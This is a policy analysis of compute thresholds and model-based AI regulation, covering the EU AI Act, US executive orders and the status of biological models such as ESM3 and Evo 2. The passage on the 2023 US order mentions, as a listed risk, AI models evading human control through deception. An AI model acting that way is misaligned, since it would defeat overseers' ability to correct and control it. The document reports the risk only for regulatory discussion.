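The Spanish presidency had wanted the number of users to be an automatic test, but the Act makes it one of several factors in designation. Designation can place a model in the strict tier when it is more dangerous than its training compute suggests. Only general-purpose models can be designated, so a narrow model cannot enter that tier, however dangerous its abilities.

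### Why 10^25

The drafts contain no explanation for why the figure fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days. The most likely reason is that the higher number would have left the strict tier empty. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold covered it and perhaps one or two rivals, while 10^26, which the US government had chosen a month earlier, probably covered no model then on sale. The European Commission later gave a more cautious justification in its questions and answers on the Act, saying that nobody yet understood well enough what models above 10^25 could do.

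The difference still matters for some models. The largest Llama 3.1 model is in the strict tier only because of the lower threshold, so Meta cannot use the open-source exemption for it.

The Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, but the compute threshold that stands in for it is fixed. The most advanced models of 2026 are far ahead of those of 2023, so a model that barely passes 10^25 may no longer match them, yet the presumption still applies. The legislators anticipated this kind of problem and let the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act. They named better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. If better algorithms allow a developer to reach a given level of ability with less compute, a regulator worried about that ability should lower the threshold, but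 one who wants to cover only the leading models should raise it as those models improve.

The Commission's guidelines also use compute to decide who is responsible for a modified model. A company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. For the largest Llama that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what Meta needed to train the 70-billion-parameter version. Very few companies that adapt a model will use that much compute. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the company compares its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold.

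### How much of the gap the new rules fill

Under the Slovenian draft, a software firm that built a CV-screening tool on a large chatbot model would have had no right to information from the model's developer. Now the developer must provide enough documentation for the firm to understand the model's abilities and limits and meet its own high-risk duties. Developers who release ordinary models as open source don't have to provide this documentation.

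The strict tier also covers some of what the use-based list misses. Clarke and colleagues asked in 2021 for a way to list systems that posed a substantial risk to society, and the strict tier's duty to assess systemic risks comes close to that. It requires the developer of a leading chatbot model to consider disinformation or weapons, even if every company building on the model has a harmless purpose. Nobody has this duty for models below the strict tier, and their developers do not have to report serious incidents or monitor the models after release. Meyers and colleagues point out that if something goes badly wrong in a product that is not high-risk and is built on a model without systemic risk, the model's developer has few obligations to help prevent it from happening again.

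The Act covers general-purpose systems, such as a finished chatbot, in much less detail than the models inside them. Negotiators dropped the French proposal to treat a possible high-risk use as an intended one. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 reach a similar result by the way they interpret broad marketing. A provider challenging the guidelines in court could point out that the legislators had drafted such a rule and then left it out.

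### Did ChatGPT break the Act?

Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators. Meyers and colleagues argue that it undermined two assumptions of the proposed AI Act: that an AI system has a specific purpose, and that companies would sell whole systems instead of models for others to build on. Critics of the EU often go further, citing ChatGPT as proof that the Act was obsolete before it became law.

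Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes the criticism. Risto Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that warned about general-purpose systems in August 2021. He accepts that the proposal had a gap but argues that people noticed it early, that successive Council presidencies worked on it, and that ChatGPT only "made it politically impossible to ignore". In his view, the legislative process worked as it should, because the EU revised the law while still negotiating it. Uuk helped to shape the provisions he is defending, so he is not a neutral source.

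The Council's drafts addressed general-purpose AI well before December 2022. Slovenia wrote an article on it a year before ChatGPT's release, and France proposed substantive duties six months before the release.

The Council's drafts give less support to the idea of steady adaptation. The Slovenian draft did suggest, as Uuk says, that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but the treatment it proposed was an exemption. The general approach then left the substance of the duties proposed by the French presidency to a later act. Every Council text before ChatGPT addressed general-purpose AI through its possible high-risk uses. None required a developer to examine, separately from those uses, the danger that its model might help someone make a weapon. That duty came from the negotiations of 2023, after Parliament had made the model itself an object of regulation.

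The gap was known before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably changed how legislators were willing to fill it. Parliament might have acted anyway, since the warnings of 2021 had been clear enough. Without ChatGPT, though, the most likely outcome was something like the general approach, with duties for some systems at a date to be decided. Sorting systems by intended purpose made general-purpose AI hard to classify, but the Slovenian presidency did not have to exempt it. France showed half a year later that the same framework allowed a different choice.

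Meyers and colleagues go further and suggest that the EU could have managed without regulating models separately. A model does nothing until someone puts it into a system, so the law could have left all responsibility with the system's provider and classified each system by its use. They give several reasons why legislators did not do this. System providers were already complaining that they could not take responsibility for faults in a model, while model developers replied that they could not take responsibility for what others did with it. Legislators also thought that some risks came from the models themselves, and they did not want one product to face different rules for each of its uses. Requiring developers to share information could perhaps have settled the dispute over responsibility, but it is harder for a law based on uses to cover risks thought to come from the models themselves.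 The Act's strict tier for models is meant to cover those risks.

### The loss of technological neutrality

EU legislators try to write laws that do not depend on a particular technology. Meyers and colleagues, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, say this principle has several purposes. These include preventing the law from favouring one technology over another that does the same job, helping laws last, and letting customers rather than the state decide which inventions succeed.

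According to the paper, most of the AI Act meets this standard, including its definition of a general-purpose model, which depends on what a model can do. The compute thresholds do not meet it, because a developer that reaches high capability by using a great deal of compute is presumed to pose a systemic risk, while a competitor that reaches the same capability with less compute is not. The paper expects the thresholds to become a worse guide to risk as developers get more out of small models, and it calls on the AI Office to reconsider them. In November 2023, the Spanish presidency had described its compromise as technology-neutral because it addressed models in general, although the same document proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

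CERRE's criticism is sound but limited. CERRE accepts that neutrality is not absolute and that a technical criterion can be acceptable if it is a reasonable proxy for risk. AI companies had asked for something specific and measurable. The Act's presumption, which developers can contest and which is backed by a power to designate models below the threshold, is also milder than a flat rule that every model above 10^25 is dangerous. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or advice, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its conclusions.

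A law that names no technology can still be tied to the products of its day, as one of CERRE's examples shows. In 2002 the EU defined an electronic communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over a network. The definition assumed that whoever provided a call also carried the signal, so some internet calling services fell outside it and escaped rules that bound telephone companies, until the EU changed the definition. The 2021 AI proposal had a similar problem. Its definition of an AI system was open to any technique, but its tiers assumed that each system had a purpose its provider could state.

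### The Code of Practice and enforcement

Articles 53 and 55 state developers' duties briefly. A developer must assess systemic risks, for example, but the Act does not prescribe a method. The legislators left such details to a Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The three governments that resisted Parliament in 2023 had wanted codes instead of binding duties. Signing this Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are still binding, so a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies.

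According to Uuk, more than twenty companies had signed by July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show separately that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations.

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, take a model off the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in July 2026 and a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise it.

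Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents involving their models. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In an open letter that month, a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of Parliament urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

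The letter's signatories also raised the problem that the strict tier's duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the figures for compute. A developer close to the threshold has some choice in how it estimates its compute.

### The review of the threshold

The Commission was already planning to revise the 10^25 threshold before it could enforce the duties attached to it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. The two governments had pursued much the same interest in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, best known in this debate for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision.

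LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. A tier designed for a handful of leading models was becoming much larger. If the AI Office readily accepts that a model well behind the leaders poses no systemic risk, the low threshold means extra paperwork for its developer, but if it rarely does, dozens of developers will have to carry out the evaluations and security work meant for the strongest models.

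Raising the threshold would make the Commission rely more on designation, because a dangerous model below the new threshold would be hard to bring into the strict tier any other way. Yet the Commission has moved more slowly on designation. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that listed further rules on the designation criteria among the items the Commission had "de-prioritized". The Commission can still designate a model under the current Annex XIII, but the annex does not weight its criteria, so developers have little way to predict when the Commission will act.

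## The 2023 US executive order and its two compute thresholds

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report to the federal government. The Spanish presidency proposed the same threshold in November. The order also set a threshold 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it.

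### The idea of a frontier model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) argued that the most capable models needed rules of their own. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not all endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" so that some duties would apply before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities.

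Most AI laws under discussion at the time dealt with particular settings, such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues thought these laws would miss some of the worst risks. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users keep finding new abilities after release, for instance by connecting a model to other software. Safeguards help, but determined users find ways around them. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta shared the parameters of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. A law that binds hospitals and police forces does little to stop a criminal who downloads such a model. The paper therefore proposed duties that begin during development, including risk assessments, outside scrutiny and reports to a regulator, and discussed licensing as a further option.

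The argument depended on a forecast, since Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous abilities. Researchers also disagreed about whether abilities really appear suddenly, because some apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

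The definition excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. The paper argued that anyone who builds a model to find the most toxic compounds intends the harm or could foresee it, so more targeted laws should cover such cases, and governments should urgently fix any gaps in those laws. This reasoning is convincing for a model built to find poisons, but much less so for a protein-design model that a university laboratory builds for medical research and somebody else misuses, because the laboratory never intended any harm. The executive order's biological threshold departed from the paper on this point.

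### Why compute became the trigger

Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, without firmly recommending it. This was probably more computation than anyone had yet used to train a model, and they estimated that that much computation alone would cost about $100 million or more.

Heim and Koessler defended the use of compute more fully in 2024, after the order had adopted it. Training compute is a rough guide to capability and is known before training. It is also easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a worse model.

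Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how much computation a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. This check works less well for a developer with its own data centres.

Compute thresholds also have the advantage of sparing small developers. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, training with 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and training with 10^25 about $7 million, so a start-up or a university was unlikely to reach 10^26. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall to about $7 million in seven years.

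Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as models improved, much as some American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. They also noted that someone could take an open model trained with less compute than the threshold and train it further until the total exceeded it. As a possible solution, they suggested minimal rules for open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. The order's reporting provisions included neither idea, but they required the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

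### The definition and the duty to report

The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), used the term "dual-use foundation model" for an AI model that:

- is trained on broad data
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels
- has tens of billions of parameters or more
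- can be used in many different contexts
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

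A company could not easily tell from this definition whether it had to report, since the last condition requires tests on a finished model. The order therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions. Until then, the reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer had used "primarily biological sequence data" (strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins).

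The requirement for tens of billions of parameters made almost no difference to general models. By the 6 × N × D formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1.7 quadrillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. But a protein model with 8 billion parameters could pass the biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP with about 2 trillion tokens and still be too small for the definition. It would also have trouble meeting the definition's conditions on broad data and a wide range of contexts. The better reading is that developers had to report such a model anyway, because the temporary conditions covered "any model" above the thresholds and the biological threshold would otherwise have covered almost nothing, though a laboratory that did not want to report could have disputed this.

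Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training process and parameters from theft or interference. They also had to share the results of red-team (adversarial) tests and describe their response. The reporting provisions did not require companies to make a model safer, nor did they let the government block its release. Heim and Koessler think the provisions still put strong pressure on companies to test and secure their models, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

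Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the cluster if its network was fast enough. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so these reports could help the government find companies able to train very large general models. The same cluster would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes, so a laboratory could pass that threshold in a few months with a far smaller cluster that nobody had to report.

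### The factor of 1,000

The order's reporting section does not explain why the biological threshold was 1,000 times lower, but it was probably because biological models were much smaller. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, lists several leading biological models trained with 10^22 FLOP or more. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each threshold was therefore somewhat above the compute that most leading developers in its field were using. No biological model in the survey would have come close to a single threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

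Only one of the biological models exceeded the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. They had finished four months before Biden signed the order, and the United States had little practical means of making them report. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI found that the compute used for biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have passed the threshold soon, and American models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 later did.

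As of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a general model above 10^26 operations, according to Heim and Koessler. The government had aimed both thresholds mainly at future models. This kept the burden small and focused attention on the models whose abilities were hardest to predict, but it assumed the models already in use were safe enough to leave alone.

The word "primarily" left a gap between the two thresholds. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science, took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and its data included large protein and gene databases. It probably did not have to report, because most of its training data was ordinary text. Epoch AI calculated that a language model trained with 10^25 FLOP could include all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in the main public databases in its training data and still be trained mostly on text. Such a model might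 match or exceed the biological abilities of a smaller specialist model that did have to report.

### One exception for biology

The lower threshold improved on a general threshold alone because it made some narrow models visible to the government before anyone misused them. It is less clear that compute was the right measure for these models. Regulating a field by compute makes sense only if more compute reliably produces more dangerous models, and Heim and Koessler found little research showing this for biology. They were more open to a threshold for large language-type models of biological sequences than for specialised tools, whose abilities depend heavily on the quality of their data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey of 1,196 models, also concludes that data limits progress in biology more than compute does.

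Many specialised tools are small. In comments to the government under the order, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, warned that the risk came from biological design tools as well as foundation models. It named ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, which researchers use to design proteins. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that such tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many academic laboratories.

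*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed setting thresholds by training data as well as compute. Regulators would begin with models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large amounts of compute (for example, 10^26 operations). They would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. Considering the data gets closer to the source of the danger, but somebody has to decide which data are sensitive and keep the list up to date.

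The order set no lower threshold for any narrow field other than biology, although its definition of a dual-use foundation model mentioned chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Researchers had repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules. Such tools are trained on small drug molecules, which are not biological sequences, so their developers had to report them only if training used more than 10^26 operations, far more than any such tool would need. The same was true of models specialised in finding software vulnerabilities.

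Regulating by model did not require these omissions. The government had already added one narrow field to a general threshold with a single clause, and the Secretary of Commerce could have added others. A lower compute threshold for chemistry might have achieved little, though. If a dangerous chemical model needs hardly any compute, a threshold that covers it will also cover much of academic chemistry, and a rule based on data or on what the model is designed to do would probably work better. A separate threshold makes more sense where the dangerous models are large for their field but much smaller than chatbots, as the leading protein models were.

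### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department began with a compulsory survey of AI companies in January 2024. On 11 September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

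The proposal did not keep the biological threshold in its binding text. In its request for comments, the bureau said it would deal with biological models above 10^23 operations in "a separate survey". A laboratory training a protein model with 10^24 operations would therefore have had no regular duty under the rule, even though the rule counted academic institutions as companies.

The bureau did not explain the separation, but its estimate of the rule's effects suggests a possible reason. It expected the thresholds for models and clusters to cover zero to 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and certified on that basis that the rule would not significantly burden small organisations. This would have been harder to certify for biological models, because universities build most of the publicly documented ones.

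For general models, the proposal was broader than the order's definition in one respect. It applied to any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the model was dangerous, had tens of billions of parameters or had learned from broad data. Those conditions remained in the definitions, but the duty to notify the government depended only on compute.

### Revocation and the voluntary order of 2026

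President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction behind both thresholds and the proposed rule. An executive order regulating uses instead of models would have been just as easy to revoke, so the resulting gap did not come from the choice between them. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress.

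Trump signed his own order on advanced models on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not restore the duty to report, but it directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also states that the scheme may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval before release.

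The new order still applies to models but selects them by tested ability instead of compute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of how well they carry out advanced cyber operations. This avoids relying on the weak link between compute and danger, and using little compute in training does not exempt a model. But the government needs a working model to test and the developer's cooperation. The 2023 order had a special threshold for biology but none for cyberattacks. The 2026 category depends entirely on cyber ability, so it excludes a protein-design model however dangerous its designs might be. The threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law, notably in California.

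## Protein and genome models: ESM3 and Evo 2 under the EU rules

Unlike Biden's executive order, the AI Act has no separate compute threshold for biological models. The Act's rules for models apply to a biological model only if it counts as general-purpose, and it is doubtful whether even the largest ones do. The main examples in this debate are ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which analyzes and generates DNA sequences.

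### What the models do

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Living things build nearly all their proteins from the same 20 kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or digesting food.

ESM3, a model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function. According to *ESM3*, the company's announcement of the model, EvolutionaryScale converted these three descriptions of billions of proteins into tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them. Scientists use the model in much the same way. They enter whatever they know or want, such as the arrangement of the few amino acids that let an enzyme break down plastic, and the model fills in the rest of the protein.

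The company tested this on green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. It gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids at the core of the natural protein and tested 96 of the resulting designs in the lab. One that differed greatly from all known proteins glowed, but 50 times less brightly than natural versions. A second round of 96, starting from that design, produced several about as bright as natural ones. The brightest differs from its closest natural relative in 96 of its 229 amino acids. EvolutionaryScale estimates that a difference this large represents more than 500 million years of evolution.

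Evo 2 applies a similar idea to DNA, whose four chemical letters carry the instructions for making proteins. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners trained it to predict the next letter in genomes from a wide range of organisms. Researchers can use it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to matter, or to write new stretches of DNA, but like ESM3, it cannot hold a conversation.

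### Many tasks, one subject

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, because a laboratory can feed the model's designs into software that ranks them or picks the ones worth testing.

The other two conditions are harder to apply because the Act does not define generality. ESM3 can generate a new protein sequence, predict the shape of a known one, propose a sequence that would fold into a given shape, and label what a protein does. A biologist would probably call these distinct tasks, but the developer's lawyer could reply that they are all ways of completing a description of a protein, and that a model with only one subject is not general.

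The Act's preamble gives some support both to counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model and to excluding it. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision. Every version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, and the model was trained to fill in hidden tokens, which is a form of self-supervision. Recital 99, however, gives large generative models as the typical example and mentions text, audio, images and video. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, take this as a sign that legislators were thinking of models that use human language. They conclude that the Act is ambiguous about biological models. NTI, an organisation outside the EU, had read the Act more broadly in *Risky Business*, which counts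 biological design tools among the generative AI whose developers must disclose safety information in the EU.

### More than 10^23 FLOP, and language

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines largely rule out treating biological models as general-purpose AI models. The Commission thought it impractical to list every ability a general-purpose model should have, and it wanted a test that small developers could easily apply. Paragraph 17 gives an indicative criterion: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

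The Commission derived its compute figure of 10^23 FLOP from Recital 98. It is roughly the compute developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the formula FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens, training a model of that size with 10^23 FLOP would take about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission checked the figure against eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

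An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains in a footnote that the draft's examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it did not consider such models representative of what the Act should cover. It therefore raised the number partly to exempt research models, which are common in biology.

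Paragraph 19 gives the reason for the language condition. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Paragraph 20 allows exceptions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it may "exceptionally" be general-purpose if it can do a wide range.

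Only some versions of ESM3 pass the compute half of the test. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports the compute for each size in its supplement. The figures for Evo 2 come from the formula. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

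| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute, in FLOP | Multiple of 10^23 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, small open version | 1.4 billion | 300 to 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 0.03 | Download |
| ESM3, medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.25 | Online service |
| ESM3, large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 | Online service |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 | Download |
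| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 | Download |

Hayes et al. trained the small open version of ESM3 on 300 billion tokens, which matches the row in their supplement for a 1.4-billion-parameter model with 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is nearly 40 times below the Commission's threshold. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that even the smallest ESM3 model exceeds the threshold tenfold, but they assign it the large version's figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The open model has the billion parameters that Recital 98 mentions, but its developer used only about a fiftieth of the training tokens that the threshold implies.

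The medium version of ESM3 also falls short of the Commission's threshold, by a factor of four, so it would be excluded even without the language condition. This version designed the new fluorescent protein, the best-known demonstration of what ESM3 can do. The smaller Evo 2 model is almost exactly at the threshold. Since the guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, its developers could reasonably report a number on either side.

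The large versions of both models meet the compute criterion but not the language criterion. ESM3 does use a little English, so Qureshi and colleagues are not quite right that it receives no human language at any stage. Users can describe the function they want with keywords from a list of about 68,000, and the model can label a protein with keywords from the same list. But choosing labels from a fixed list is far from communicating or reasoning in sentences. The Commission excludes even a speech-transcription model, which writes whole sentences, if transcription is all it can do.

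That leaves the exception in paragraph 20. One of the Commission's examples of a model outside the rules is one that models "weather patterns or physical systems", and Qureshi and colleagues think this description closely matches ESM3. The match is looser than they suggest, because the Commission excludes such a model only if its tasks are narrow, and it is disputed whether ESM3's are. EvolutionaryScale could argue that the exception covers ESM3, but it has little reason to.

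### General-purpose first, systemic risk second

A biological model that is not general-purpose cannot be placed in the strict tier, however dangerous it is, because both routes in Article 51 apply only to "a general-purpose AI model".

Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input and output, but it matters only when the Commission is deciding whether to designate a model that already counts as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues say this mention shows that legislators had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, and Recital 110 supports it by naming biological risks and lower barriers to developing weapons. But legislators could also have been thinking of a chatbot that can read DNA as well as text, since that model would already be general-purpose.

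Even if the Commission accepted the large ESM3 model as general-purpose, it would still have to justify designating it as a systemic risk. Training the model took about a ninth of the compute that creates the presumption of systemic risk, and the model can do almost nothing that a leading chatbot can. The Commission would probably have to compare it with other protein models. Annex XIII can be read to allow this, because it refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output.

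Classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model would do little for biosecurity unless it were also designated as posing systemic risk. The ordinary duties, such as having a copyright policy, are poorly suited to a model trained on protein databases. Only designation would require EvolutionaryScale to assess and reduce the risk that its model could help someone cause an outbreak.

### Proposals to bring biological models in

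Melissa Hopkins, a health-security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, criticised the guidelines in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (2025), three months after the model rules took effect. She writes that chatbots may help more people attempt a biological attack, while specialised biological models may make an attack or a laboratory accident much more destructive. The Code of Practice recognises both dangers, but the guidelines seem to exclude most of the models that could create the second. She describes this as partly a future danger and wants the rules in place before developers release stronger models.

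She first suggests that the Commission confirm that proteins and DNA are languages for the purposes of paragraph 17. The guidelines do not require the language to be human, and the chip company Nvidia has advertised Evo 2 as a model of the "language of life". This is the weaker of her arguments, partly because Nvidia's advertising is poor evidence of what the Commission meant. The Commission specifies in footnotes that text includes computer code and that audio includes speech, but it does not mention biological sequences. In its example of a chess model, it also assumes that the model does not generate text, even though players write chess moves as letters and numbers.

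Her second suggestion relies on paragraph 20 and is more persuasive. Hopkins argues that ESM3 stores a great deal of biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, structure and function, which are close to the abilities the Commission associates with language. Article 3(63) requires distinct tasks, not distinct subjects. The Commission also accepts image generators as general-purpose because they can produce a wide range of pictures, although it acknowledges that they usually do less than language models. A similar argument applies to a model that can propose almost any kind of protein. But the argument might also extend to weather models, which may do many different things within meteorology, so the Commission would need a reason to treat biology differently.

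Hopkins adds that even a narrow biological model could qualify as general-purpose if its output can serve as another model's input. This reading is too broad, because almost any software component can provide input to another, and the Act already requires a model to be general as well as suitable for use in other systems.

She would prefer the Commission to publish clear criteria instead of deciding model by model, since individual decisions might be inconsistent and the AI Office might not hear about some models. She responds to the objection that regulation would hold back useful research by arguing that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the Act exempts models developed solely for research. She thinks the large ESM3 model falls outside that exemption because it is on the EU market.

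Qureshi and colleagues reached much the same diagnosis in May 2026 and set out four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly, accept ESM3 as general-purpose under the present Act, and then designate it as a model with systemic risk.
- It could revise the guidelines, by dropping the language condition, adding an exception to it, or recognising models that do many distinct tasks within one specialised field.
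- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that a model meeting the criteria in Annex XIII can enter the strict tier whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the European Biotech Act that the Commission proposed in 2025.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but would rather combine it with new guidelines. The Commission could do both without Parliament or the national governments. Amending the Act would be slower but legally safer, because guidelines cannot change its definition and a developer could ask the Court of Justice to reject an overly broad reading of it.

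The corrected compute figure weakens the second remedy. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the open version of ESM3 because it is the version a malicious user could most easily copy and run. If the Commission dropped the language condition, the large version would count as general-purpose, but the open version would still have used too little training compute. The Commission could include it only by finding it exceptionally general despite its size. Export controls would not help much either, because they usually exempt software already in the public domain and, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge, do not address misuse inside the EU.

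The Commission does not appear to have adopted any of these changes to its guidelines in 2026. In late August its web page for the guidelines still listed the documents of 18 July 2025. A legal update by Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a slip, since the day and month match the 2025 text and the official page shows no later version. However, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, did address the subject in *Biological AI models* (2026), which examines 480 such models and identifies policy questions for the EU.

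### How much danger the tools add

The case for changing the rules depends on whether biological models make serious harm more likely, and experts disagree about this. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that these models may pose greater risks than chatbots and probably need their own policy. Peppin et al. (2025) reviewed research on both chatbots and biological tools and found much of it speculative, with immature methods that readers could not easily check. In their judgement, the available studies suggested that current models posed no immediate risk.

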